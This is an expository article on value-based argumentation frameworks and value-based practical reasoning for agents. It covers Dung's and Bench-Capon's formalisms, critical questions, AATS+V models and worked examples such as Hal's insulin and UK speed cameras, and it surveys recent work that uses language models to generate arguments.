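# Value-based argumentation frameworks and value-based practical reasoning for agents

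## What a value-based argumentation framework is

A value-based argumentation framework is a formal model of a dispute about what to do. It represents each argument as a node in a graph, draws an arrow wherever one argument attacks another, and labels every argument with the value it promotes, such as life, privacy or property. People who rank those values differently can draw different conclusions from the same graph. The model can be used to work out which conclusions depend on the ranking and which hold under any ranking. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced the idea in 2002 in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, and his longer 2003 paper, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gave it the form that later work builds on. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since used it to model reasoning in law, politics and ethics, and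 to let software agents choose and justify their actions.

### Disagreement without error

Two people can accept the same facts and the same arguments and still disagree about what to do. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives the example of two colleagues who have to travel from Liverpool to Paris for a conference. One argues for the plane because it is quicker, and the other for the train because it is much more pleasant. Neither can deny the other's argument, but they disagree because one cares more about speed and the other more about comfort.

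The Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman built a theory of argument around cases like this. In 1950 he and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published an article on logic and rhetoric, which Bolduc and Frank (2023) translate into English in *The Intellectual and Cultural Origins of Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca's New Rhetoric Project*. The article distinguishes logic, which deals with truth, from rhetoric, in which a speaker starts from what an audience already accepts and tries to win its adherence to something further. An argument's success therefore depends on its audience, and audiences may differ over any step in the reasoning as well as over the premises. Perelman drew many of his examples from the courts, where both parties may have sound arguments and the judge still has to prefer one side and give reasons for the preference. He thought that judges find those reasons in the values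 that the legislature wanted to protect.

McMaster University's teaching notes on Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's main book, *The New Rhetoric*, record the objection that persuasion looks like a poor standard of an argument's quality, since bad arguments sometimes persuade people and good ones sometimes don't. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca partly answered this with the "universal audience", an imagined assembly that only facts and universally accepted values could win over. But they conceded that every period and every culture imagines its own universal audience, so much of the relativism remains. Bench-Capon's framework limits the audience in a more mechanical way. An audience may choose how to rank the values, but not which arguments are considered or which of them attack which, because the model assumes that the disputants already agree about both.

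Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, use the philosopher John Searle's notion of "direction of fit" to explain why people can rationally rank values differently. A belief about the past or the present has to fit the world. There is only one actual world, with one history, so a question of fact has a right answer, and enough information ought to bring the parties to it. Letting wishes influence that answer is wishful thinking. Action has the opposite direction of fit, because people act to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, so two people who want different ones can disagree even when both have all the information and neither has made a mistake in logic.

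Atkinson and Bench-Capon extend the point to judges. Between 2000 and 2018, the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases by five votes to four, and the dissenting judges published reasons that nobody would call irrational. Where precedents leave a case open, the judges are deciding what the law will be, so their values have a legitimate role in the decision.

The argument depends heavily on Searle's premise that each of the competing sets of values may be rationally acceptable. Someone who thinks that certain rankings are wrong could accept the whole point about direction of fit and reply that it shows only that facts cannot settle which ranking is right. Bench-Capon does not try to answer this. He notes that one could object to a practical argument by denying that its value is a good worth promoting, but he sets that objection aside. In his model, all parties treat every value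 as a good and differ only about relative weight.

### Dung's framework

Value-based argumentation frameworks build on an earlier formalism without values. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation between them. The arguments have no internal structure and are characterized only by what they attack and what attacks them.

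Dung then defines which arguments a rational agent could accept together. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of S, and the argument is then acceptable with respect to S. A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends all its own members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Each preferred extension represents a coherent position that someone could defend against every attack in the graph.

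Dung illustrates the definitions with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war, about which side is blocking negotiations. The first speaker complains that the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise hers either. If the exchange stops there, each argument attacks the other, each can defend itself, and there are two preferred extensions with one argument in each. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. This new argument attacks the second speaker's reply, and nothing attacks it. Now the reply has no defence, and the only preferred extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments. (He has had the last word, which is the principle that Dung set out to capture. Whether the accusation is true is another matter,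 and the graph has no room for it until someone attacks it.)

Every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be the empty set, and many have several. Bench-Capon calls a reasoner credulous if they accept an argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension, and sceptical if they accept only those that belong to all of them. Neither attitude is much help in a practical dispute. In the regular argument over income tax, for example, one party wants to raise it to promote equality and the other wants to lower it to promote enterprise. If the two arguments attack each other, Dung's framework gives two preferred extensions and no reason to choose between them. People do have a reason, which is that they care more about equality or more about enterprise, but Dung's framework leaves it out because it ignores the content of arguments.

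### Adding values and audiences

Bench-Capon puts the missing information back by extending Dung's pair to five components, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩:

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- attacks is a relation on AR, as in Dung, with the restriction that no argument attacks itself.
- V is a non-empty set of values.
- val is a function that gives each argument one value from V, the value that someone promotes or defends by accepting the argument.
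- P is the set of possible audiences.

An audience here is just an ordering of the values, so two people with the same ordering count as one audience, however different they are otherwise. Two values have two complete orderings, three have six, and n have n!, so the work of checking every audience can grow quickly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that P need not contain every ordering. A modeller can restrict it to the orderings held by the parties to the dispute. The set of audiences was the main change from the 2002 paper, which used a single value preference and so described one audience at a time. Including the whole set makes it possible to ask what different audiences have in common.

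The framework distinguishes attack from defeat. Argument x defeats argument y for audience a if and only if x attacks y and a does not rank val(y) above val(x). An attack therefore succeeds if the two arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. In the tax dispute, for an audience that ranks equality above enterprise, the attack on the argument for raising taxes fails and the reverse attack succeeds, so the audience has a single preferred extension. An audience that ranks enterprise above equality gets the opposite result.

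Dung's other definitions carry over once defeat replaces attack. A set is conflict-free for an audience if, whenever one member attacks another, the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. Admissible sets and preferred extensions are then defined as before. In practice, one can delete every attack that fails for the audience from the graph and treat the rest as an ordinary Dung framework. If the original graph has no cycle of attacks whose arguments all have the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty.

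An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience in P, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to some preferred extension of at least one audience in P. By these definitions, objectively acceptable arguments are also subjectively acceptable, but Bench-Capon generally keeps the second label for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience can accept is indefensible. "Objectively" here means that, given this graph and these audiences, no difference over values lets anyone reject the argument, not that the argument is true.

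If all the arguments have the same value, every attack succeeds for every audience, and the model reduces to Dung's. At the other extreme, if every argument has its own value, ranking the values is equivalent to ranking the arguments individually. An argument with an attacker can then never be objectively acceptable, because some audience will rank the attacker's value highest. Bench-Capon expects useful models to lie near the first extreme, with few values and many arguments, and he thinks two values are enough for many disputes.

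### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before collapsing into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was Hal justified, and does he owe Carla compensation?

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed the case in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), and Bench-Capon represents Coleman's position with three arguments. Argument A, which promotes life, is that Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives. Argument B, which promotes property, is that it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights; B attacks A. Argument C, which also promotes property, is that Hal does not infringe Carla's rights if he compensates her; C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, and C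 has the same value as B, so C defeats B for every audience. With B defeated, every audience accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

George Christie, another legal theorist, did not want to insist on payment. His view adds argument D, which attacks C and promotes life. According to D, Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. Christie reasons that if a poor Hal would owe nothing, a Hal with money should owe nothing either.

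In Dung's framework, without values, this addition would be a disaster for Hal. D has no attacker, so it stands and removes C. With C gone, nothing answers B, so B stands and removes A. The only preferred extension is {B, D}, and an argument that Christie brought in on Hal's side has destroyed the case for saying that he was justified. Values change the result because they change which attacks succeed:

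| Attack | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| D (life) on C (property) | succeeds | fails |
| C (property) on B (property) | succeeds if C stands | succeeds if C stands |
| B (property) on A (life) | fails | succeeds if B stands |

An audience that ranks life first accepts D, because nothing attacks it. D defeats C, because C promotes the lesser value. C was the only attacker of B, so the audience also accepts B. B attacks A, but the attack fails because A promotes life. The preferred extension is {A, B, D}, so for this audience Hal was justified in taking the insulin, it is still wrong in general to infringe property rights, and he need not pay.

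For the audience that ranks property first, D is again acceptable because nothing attacks it, but its attack on C now fails. C is therefore acceptable, and it defeats B because the two share a value. B's attack on A would have succeeded for this audience, but B is itself defeated, so A is acceptable too. The preferred extension is {A, C, D}, so this audience accepts that Hal was justified, that nobody should die of poverty, and that Hal must nevertheless compensate Carla.

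A and D appear in both sets, so they are objectively acceptable. B and C each appear in only one, so they are only subjectively acceptable. Someone on Coleman's side and someone on Christie's can therefore agree that Hal did nothing unjustified, although one resists the attack on A outright and the other relies on compensation to answer it. They still disagree about whether Hal must pay, which depends on whether life or property ranks higher. Dung's framework, which ignores values, rules out A and endorses B. Once values are included, A is acceptable to everyone, while accepting B depends on how one ranks them.

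In both preferred extensions, one argument attacks another (B attacks A in one, D attacks C in the other). Critics of the framework see this as a flaw, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson think it reflects how people decide. Someone who takes the train to Paris because it is more pleasant can still accept that the plane is quicker.

### Why fact ranks first

A defender of compensation who wants to win over the audience that ranks life first might naturally attack D by arguing that poverty is no defence to theft, since courts prosecute starving people who steal food. This argument promotes property, so the attack fails for that audience, and an audience that ranks property first already accepts C. Only another argument that promotes life can defeat Christie's position for the audience that ranks life first.

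Bench-Capon supplies argument F, that Hal is endangering Carla's life by using up insulin that she may need. F attacks A, and both promote life, so the attack succeeds however life and property are ranked. Christie might answer with C, on the ground that proper compensation keeps Carla out of danger. But C promotes property, so its attack on F succeeds only for an audience that ranks property above life. It is rather strange that only this audience can now accept A, the argument that one may take property to save a life. A was objectively acceptable until F was added, which shows how much objective acceptance depends on which arguments happen to be in the graph.

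The usual version of the story prevents this by having Hal check that Carla has plenty of insulin before he uses hers. The argument that she has plenty, G, attacks F and should defeat it, because someone with ample insulin is in no danger from losing a little. But G states a fact and promotes no social good. If "fact" were a value like any other, an audience could rank life above it, resist G's attack and go on treating Carla as endangered when she is not. Direction of fit rules this out, because an audience can choose how to rank life against property but not how much insulin Carla has.

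Bench-Capon solves this by treating fact as a value and requiring every audience to rank it above all others. G then defeats F for everybody, and A is again objectively acceptable, which from here on means accepted under every ordering that puts fact first. In his 2002 paper, factual arguments had no value of their own, and he assigned them whichever value the audience ranked highest. The later method has the same effect but makes the requirement explicit, as a restriction on who counts as an audience. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, who call the top value "truth", apply it to the journey to Paris. If there is a train strike, the argument for taking the train fails however much the traveller prefers comfort to speed.

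Ranking fact first does not help when the facts are in doubt. Suppose someone replies to G with argument H, that Carla does not have ample insulin. G and H attack each other and share the value of fact, so no ordering of the values can decide between them, and even a single audience now has two preferred extensions. An audience that ranks property above life accepts A either way, because if it rejects G it can still use C to defeat F. For an audience that ranks life above property, the status of A depends on whether Carla has ample insulin. If this audience accepts G, it also accepts A, but if it accepts H, F is reinstated and defeats A. An opponent determined not to be persuaded can choose to believe H. Bench-Capon concludes that a persuasive case for A requires settling the factual question beforehand, which is why those who tell the story in Hal's defence have him check Carla's supply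 before he takes any.

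## Turning a decision into arguments with the practical reasoning scheme

Bench-Capon took most of the arguments about Hal's insulin from legal theorists and decided for himself which value each one promoted. An agent making a decision has to build its own arguments from what it knows about its situation and the actions open to it. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon developed a method for doing this, which consists of a template for arguments in favour of an action, a list of seventeen questions for finding objections, and a formal model of the situation from which a program can generate the arguments and objections.

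### From goals to values

Philosophers since Aristotle have studied the "practical syllogism", reasoning that ends in an action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon start from an example by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A traveller has to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train would get him there on time, so he decides to catch it.

The traveller could accept both premises and still sensibly do something else, so the argument is not the deduction it appears to be. An earlier train might be safer. The trip might prevent him from doing something he would prefer to being in London, or have side effects bad enough to put him off. Searle acknowledges these problems by adding "all things considered" to both premises in his version of the syllogism, but this doesn't explain how to do the considering.

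In 1996, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton described argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. If a scheme's premises are true, they create a presumption in favour of the conclusion, and the presumption lasts until someone raises a "critical question" that the arguer cannot answer. In one of Walton's schemes for practical reasoning, agent a has goal G and doing A is sufficient (in another version, necessary) for achieving G, so a ought to do A. The four critical questions are whether there are other ways of achieving G, whether A is possible, whether the agent has other goals to take into account, and whether A has other consequences to take into account.

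These questions cover the traveller's doubts, but they don't help him to resolve them. If he finds a second train that also reaches London by 4.15, both trains achieve the goal, and the scheme contains nothing that could make one of them better. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore extended it to five parts:

- R, the current circumstances
- A, the action that the agent should perform in those circumstances
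- S, the new circumstances that A will bring about
- G, the goal that S will realise
- V, the value that realising G will promote

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, treat an argument of this form as a presumptive justification, as Walton did. The addition of V gives it two advantages. First, it separates what will happen (S) from what the agent wants out of it (G) and from why the agent wants that (V). Someone who wants to be in London to see a friend might do just as well by inviting the friend to visit, but only a person who knows the reason for the trip can suggest it. Second, V is exactly what the function val needs. Every argument built from the scheme arrives with its value attached, so an audience's ordering can decide between two arguments for incompatible actions. (The scheme takes the list of values as given, and drawing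 up that list is a problem of its own.)

The scheme also has a negative version, for arguing that an agent should not perform an action because it would bring about circumstances that demote a value.

### Seventeen ways to object

Atkinson and her colleagues first listed sixteen critical questions for the extended scheme and later added a seventeenth. The table groups the questions by what they challenge.

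| Challenge to | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as described (CQ1)? Are they even possible (CQ12)? Is the action possible (CQ13)? |
| The consequences | Will the action have the stated consequences (CQ2)? Will these realise the goal (CQ3)? Will the goal promote the value (CQ4)? Are the consequences possible (CQ14)? Is the goal achievable at all (CQ15)? |
| The choice over alternatives | Is there another way to get the same consequences (CQ5), the same goal (CQ6) or the same value (CQ7)? Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value (CQ11)? |
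| The side effects | Does the action have a side effect that demotes the intended value (CQ8) or some other value (CQ9)? Does it promote some other value (CQ10)? |
| The legitimacy of the value | Is the value a legitimate one (CQ16)? |
| The actions of others | Could other agents act so that the action leads somewhere else (CQ17)? |

CQ10 makes sense as an objection to someone's motives, even though promoting a second value normally counts in an action's favour. A motorist who thinks the government installs speed cameras to collect fines may accept the cameras but still reject the official reason for them.

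People often fail to separate these objections. *Using Argumentation to Structure E-Participation in Policy Making*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Wyner, describes a popular petition against lowering the UK's national speed limit. Its two claims were that a lower limit would make no difference to road deaths and that the cut in carbon emissions would be too small to justify it. People could only endorse both claims or neither, so the government could not tell from the signatures which one had persuaded them. The first claim is an instance of CQ2, and accident statistics could answer it. Anyone making the second claim accepts that emissions would fall but disputes that the fall is worth the inconvenience, so this objection depends partly on values.

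How to settle an objection depends on which stage of reasoning it belongs to. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, distinguish three stages: representing the problem, resolving uncertainties about the situation, and choosing an action. Eight of the questions belong to the first stage because they challenge the description of what is possible, what causes what, and which values are at stake. CQ1 and CQ17 belong to the second, and the other seven, CQ5 to CQ11, to the third. An audience's value ordering matters only in the third stage, which gives the same protection against wishful thinking that Bench-Capon got by ranking fact above every other value.

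CQ17 is easy to raise, because other people could nearly always do something unexpected. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore require the objector to argue, using the same kind of scheme, that the other agent has reason to act in that way. Whether this argument succeeds depends on that agent's value ordering.

### A model that generates the arguments

A program cannot use the scheme until it has a precise account of circumstances, actions and consequences. Atkinson and Bench-Capon get this from the action-based alternating transition system (AATS), which Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek introduced in 2005. They add values to it and call the result an AATS+V. It has these components:

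- Q is a finite set of states, and q0 is the initial state.
- Ag is a set of agents, and each agent i has its own set of actions, Ac_i.
- J is the set of joint actions. A joint action j contains one action for each agent, all performed at once, and jⁱ is agent i's part in it. The word "joint" does not imply that the agents cooperate.
- ρ gives the states in which an agent can perform each action.
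- τ gives the result of a joint action, so τ(q, j) is the state that follows if the agents perform j in state q.
- Φ is a set of propositions, and π(q) is the set of those that are true in state q.
- V is a set of values.
- δ labels transitions with values. δ(qx, qy, v) is +, – or = according to whether moving from qx to qy promotes v, demotes it or leaves it alone.

Later versions add a function ε, which attaches the same labels to joint actions, because an activity can promote a value regardless of the state it leads to. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, Tom enjoys fishing but Dick doesn't. They get fish whichever of them goes fishing, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure.

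In these terms, the scheme says that agent i should perform action α in the initial state qx as its part in joint action jn if three conditions hold:

- τ(qx, jn) = qy, so the joint action leads to qy.
- Some proposition p is true in one of qx and qy and false in the other. This change is the goal.
- δ(qx, qy, v) = + for some value v.

The critical questions become conditions that a program can check:

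- CQ7, another way to promote the same value: there is a joint action jm ≠ jn such that τ(qx, jm) = qz and δ(qx, qz, v) = +. (For this to be a real alternative, agent i's own part in jm should differ too, which the published formula does not require.)
- CQ9, a side effect on another value: δ(qx, qy, w) = – for some w ≠ v.
- CQ17, the actions of others: there is a joint action jm ≠ jn in which agent i does the same thing, jmⁱ = jnⁱ, but τ(qx, jm) ≠ τ(qx, jn).

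We then find arguments by going through the transitions from the initial state. Each + gives an argument for an action and each – gives an argument against one. In *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon wrote a Prolog program for criticising justifications with such a model.

### Speed cameras from start to finish

*Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2011) applies the method to UK road policy, where the government wants to reduce road deaths and is considering speed cameras. Each state in the model records whether there are too many road deaths, whether many motorists speed, and whether the government intrudes on people's privacy. In the initial state, q0, there are too many deaths and many motorists speed, but privacy is intact.

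The decision involves four values. A transition promotes life (L) if it reduces road deaths to an acceptable level, and compliance (C) if it gets motorists to obey the speed limits. Budget (B) is the cost to the government, and cameras reduce freedom (F) when they intrude on privacy.

The government can install cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Motorists can slow down or keep speeding. A third agent, "Nature", stands for whatever else determines whether deaths fall. These are the joint actions available in q0:

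| Joint action | Government | Motorists | Deaths fall? | New state | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j0 | does nothing | keep speeding | no | q0 | – | – |
| j1 | installs cameras | keep speeding | no | q4 | B | F |
| j2 | installs cameras | slow down | yes | q5 | L, C | F |
| j3 | installs cameras | slow down | no | q6 | C | F |
| j4 | educates | slow down | yes | q2 | L, C | B |
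| j5 | educates | keep speeding | yes | q3 | L | B |

(In the published tables, j1 leads back to q0. This must be a slip, since q0 has no cameras and no loss of privacy, and both the diagram and the arguments require q4.) The government buys only as many cameras as it can afford, so their cost does not count against the budget, and if motorists ignore them, the fines produce a surplus. Education costs more than the government has allotted and brings in no revenue.

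The plus signs in the table yield five arguments for acting, and the minus signs yield two against:

- PR1: install cameras, to reach q5 and promote life.
- PR2: install cameras, to reach q5 or q6 and promote compliance.
- PR3: install cameras, to reach q4 and promote the budget.
- PR4: educate motorists, to reach q2 or q3 and promote life.
- PR5: educate motorists, to reach q2 and promote compliance.
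- NPR1: do not install cameras, because that would demote freedom.
- NPR2: do not educate motorists, because that would demote the budget.

NPR1 attacks PR1, PR2 and PR3, and NPR2 attacks PR4 and PR5. PR1 and PR2 also attack PR4 and PR5, and vice versa, because they support different policies. CQ17 adds three factual objections. Ob1, that motorists may not slow down, attacks PR1, PR2 and PR5. Ob2, that slower driving may not save lives, attacks PR1. Ob3, that motorists may slow down, attacks PR3, which relies on their fines.

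The factual questions come first. Atkinson and colleagues suggest looking at pilot studies, accident statistics and the experience of other countries, but for the example they assume that motorists will slow down and fewer people will die as a result. These assumptions defeat Ob1 and Ob2 but not Ob3, which defeats PR3. This leaves a choice between cameras, supported by PR1 and PR2, and education, supported by PR4 and PR5, with one value-based objection to each.

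Nothing attacks NPR1 or NPR2, so each defeats its targets unless the audience prefers the target's value. Cameras therefore survive if the audience ranks life or compliance above freedom, and education survives if it ranks life or compliance above the budget. The outcomes for six orderings are:

| Value ordering | Arguments for cameras | Arguments for education | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B > L > F > C | PR1 survives | both defeated | install cameras |
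| B > C > F > L | PR2 survives | both defeated | install cameras |
| B > F > L > C | both defeated | both defeated | do neither |
| F > B > L > C | both defeated | both defeated | do neither |
| F > L > B > C | both defeated | PR4 survives | educate motorists |
| L > F > B > C | PR1 survives | PR4 survives | tie |

Atkinson and colleagues discuss the first ordering at greatest length. Under it, they treat the budget as a hard limit and accept a loss of privacy to save lives, but not merely to enforce the speed limit. The preferred extension contains both PR1 and NPR1, the objection that PR1 resists. They call such an objection "ineffective". The government goes ahead despite having no answer to it, so the objection marks a weak point in the case for cameras.

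The fourth row differs from the published analysis. Atkinson and colleagues, and later Atkinson and Bench-Capon in a chapter, say that an audience with the ordering F > B > L > C would educate motorists. But this audience ranks the budget above life, so NPR2 defeats PR4, as in the row above. An audience would choose education only if it ranked life (or compliance) above the budget, as in F > L > B > C.

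Their way of breaking the tie also needs a qualification. If money is available, so that life can outrank the budget, they favour education because NPR1 then no longer has to coexist with an argument that it attacks. But if education is chosen, NPR2 has to coexist with PR4, which it attacks. The tie-break works if the government has enough spare money for education not to strain the budget, because j4 and j5 then no longer demote B and NPR2 disappears. If money is still short and only the ranking has changed, either choice overrides one objection.

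The four values can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. On the same factual assumptions, four orderings favour cameras, four favour education, four favour neither, and the twelve that put life or compliance first produce a tie. No argument for either policy is objectively acceptable, but both objections are. Hal's case was easier because two audiences with opposite priorities could at least agree that he was justified.

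A change in the facts can affect the decision as much as a change in the value ordering. If motorists keep speeding past the cameras, Ob1 defeats PR1 and PR2, but PR3 is reinstated. The audience with B > L > F > C ranks the budget above freedom, so it still installs the cameras, but for the fines. If motorists slow down and just as many people die, Ob2 defeats PR1. PR2 is then the only argument left for the cameras, and NPR1 defeats it because this audience ranks freedom above compliance. The government can't afford education either, so it does nothing.

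### How a model can mislead

Atkinson and colleagues built their model in four versions, imagining the responses a government might get to a consultation paper. In the first version, the government could install speed cameras or not, life was the only value, and slower driving was certain to save lives. A program could build only one argument from this model, in favour of cameras, with no opposing value. The second version added Nature because some respondents doubted that speeding caused the deaths. It then added compliance because supporters of cameras replied that obeying the law was worthwhile in itself. The third version added education and the budget, and the fourth added privacy and freedom.

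A program working with the first model could not have raised CQ7 by proposing education, because that model had no such action. Sometimes an analyst leaves an action out on purpose. In the 2011 paper, the analyst leaves out a proposal to recruit more traffic police, knowing that the recruits could not be found. Reordering the values cannot restore a missing option. Yet modellers have a strong reason to leave things out, because n propositions can produce 2ⁿ states, and n agents with m actions each can produce mⁿ joint actions.

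In the final model, education still always reduces deaths. It does so in both j4 and j5, whether or not motorists slow down. Atkinson and colleagues remark that PR4 is the only argument immune to factual objections, and they explain that trained drivers would control their cars better even at speed. They may be right about drivers, but PR4 is immune because of how the model was built. Adding a row to the table in which education does not reduce deaths would produce an objection to PR4 just like Ob2.

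The labels are also coarse. A + for life means that deaths have fallen to an acceptable level, whatever the size of the drop. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that δ could return numbers instead, and *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) takes a step in that direction. In that framework, each agent has its own view of how far a fact promotes or violates a value, and a threshold below which it ignores the effect.

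Another limitation is that the scheme covers only the next state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an old puzzle to argue that this matters less than it might seem. A farmer must get a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. Without him there, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. He values keeping his possessions most, then making progress, then the dog's company. At each step he picks the action that best serves these values, and he gets everything across in seven crossings without planning ahead. He takes the chicken, returns alone, takes the dog for its company, brings the chicken back, takes the seeds, returns alone and takes the chicken again.

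The fourth crossing is the difficult one, because bringing the chicken back looks like the opposite of progress. The farmer does it because the modellers split progress into two values and made returning an item less bad than repeating an earlier position. Their reason was that a backward step to a new position might lead to a solution, so they were looking ahead when they chose the values. Without the split, taking either animal back would count equally against progress, and the farmer's fondness for the dog would favour taking the dog back.

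In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that some decisions require looking beyond the next action. Suppose a chess player can either force a draw at once or make a safe move first. After the safe move, he can still draw if his opponent replies correctly, and he wins easily if his opponent blunders. If he considers only a single move, the safe move just takes time, which is a reason against it, but looking one move further shows that it offers a chance of winning at no risk. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore add new kinds of reason to the scheme, such as performing an action because it makes a goal achievable on the next move, or avoiding one because it puts something at risk.

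### Arguments about whole plans

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) handles look-ahead by constructing arguments about complete plans. It uses a modal logic in which □_α p means that p holds after action α. A plan for the agent's goal p is a sequence of actions (α₁, …, αₙ) for which □_α₁ … □_αₙ p is true in the current state. If any step of plan λ promotes a value v, the agent can construct an "ordinary" argument ⟨+v, λ⟩ for following the plan. If any step demotes v, the agent can construct a "blocking" argument ⟨–v, ¬λ⟩ against following it.

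Their example is a robot on its way to a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety above keeping itself in good condition, and good condition above privacy. It has three plans:

- Take a short cut through the neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy.
- Take the normal path, which promotes privacy, and cross the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety.
- Take the normal path, use the crosswalk, which promotes safety, and then step into water, which demotes good condition.

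Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if its target has the more important value. The safety argument for the third plan therefore defeats both the objection about the water and the privacy argument for the second plan. The only preferred extension supports the third plan. Luo and colleagues prove that all the ordinary arguments in an extension support the same plan, so the agent never receives contradictory advice from a single extension.

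That extension does not contain the objection about the water. In the speed camera model, NPR1 attacks PR1 but PR1 does not attack it back, so NPR1 remains accepted even when the audience overrides it. Here the attacks are mutual, so the overridden objection is rejected. An agent that later had to explain itself would have no accepted argument it could use to tell its user that it got wet for a reason.

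The framework also gives the robot no argument for taking the short cut through the garden. The short cut leads to the pharmacy, but it promotes none of the robot's values. If it were the only route, the robot would have no argument for going to the pharmacy, even though its user had sent it for medicine. A modeller can avoid this problem by adding a value that fetching the medicine promotes.

Luo and colleagues assume a single agent, a single goal and actions whose results are certain, and they leave other agents to future work. These assumptions let their robot look as far ahead as it needs to, but without other agents the framework has no counterpart to CQ17. The original scheme allows for what other agents may do but looks only one step ahead.

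Some argumentation systems choose between options without representing their consequences. In *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues, 2017), a cleaning robot decides which box to move by ranked criteria: first how near the box is to the robot, then how near it is to the store, then its size. Its arguments have conclusions such as "box 1 is better than box 3". This is enough when every option amounts to moving a box to the same place, but it would not help a government that had to find out whether motorists would slow down.

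### Generating the arguments with language models

In the speed camera example, people wrote the model and a program could then derive the arguments. Language models can produce arguments directly from text, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 use them with schemes close to this one. The prompts in *R-Debater* (2025), a system that generates debate speeches, include a pattern called "value-based argumentation". The language model has to identify the values in conflict, rank them and argue from that ranking, for example that environmental protection must come before economic growth. The ranking is therefore part of the argument, whereas in Bench-Capon's framework it belongs to the audience, which is why one set of arguments can serve people with different priorities.

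Other work focuses on the critical questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate such questions with language models. The entry's templates for practical reasoning cover conflicting goals and alternative actions, much as Walton's questions do. Its template for arguments from values includes a question about whether the value is genuinely positive, which is close to CQ16. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provides a benchmark for the same task.

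*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses critical questions to test a language model's own moral arguments. Evaluators identify the scheme of each argument, put the matching questions to the model and score its answers. The scheme determines the questions, so the model cannot select them. *TRACE* (2026), a method for checking the reasoning of AI agents, analyses the argument that advertisements should not appear in children's programmes because they can deceive. It separates the causal claim that removing them would reduce the harm from the value premise, which evidence alone cannot establish. Atkinson and Bench-Capon make much the same distinction between CQ2 and CQ4.

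*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) comes closer to generating a whole graph. A language model takes the perspective of each speaker in a debate and produces arguments for and against a claim, and a formula then computes a number for the claim's strength from the graph. There is no value ordering that a reader could change to see what a different audience would conclude.

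Little published work, if any, seems to use a language model to fill in all five parts of the practical reasoning scheme or to draft an AATS+V. Help would be most useful in the drafting, because the first speed camera model left out education, privacy and any doubt about whether slower driving saves lives. A language model might well have suggested all three. Someone would still have to check the transitions it proposed, since one wrong label in the table can reverse the recommendation.

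## Choosing the values and attaching them to arguments

A program can derive arguments from an AATS+V only after someone has listed the values and decided which transitions promote them. Either decision can determine the outcome before any audience ranks the values.

### What separates a value from a goal

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants, and a value is the reason for wanting it. Kenny's traveller has the goal of being in London at 4.15. If he is going there to see a friend, the value is friendship. Once he has achieved this goal, he can forget about it, but he will go on valuing friendship, which will give him other goals.

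Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat values as the source of goals. A value can give an agent the goal of achieving, removing, maintaining or avoiding something. The formal version of their scheme covers only achieving and removing, because it requires some proposition to change between the old state and the new one. In the river-crossing example, the farmer wants to keep his seeds, but keeping them changes no proposition, so this goal appears only in arguments against crossings that would lose them.

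### A list for the problem or a general list

Modellers usually write a short list of values for the problem in front of them, as Atkinson and colleagues did for the speed cameras. The alternative is to take a general list from psychology. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention two attempts: van der Weide and colleagues used Shalom Schwartz's theory of values in 2009, and Bench-Capon used Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs in 2020. Maslow's hierarchy runs from bodily needs and safety up to self-fulfilment, so it suggests an ordering as well as a list. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values in four groups:

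- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people close to us) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature)

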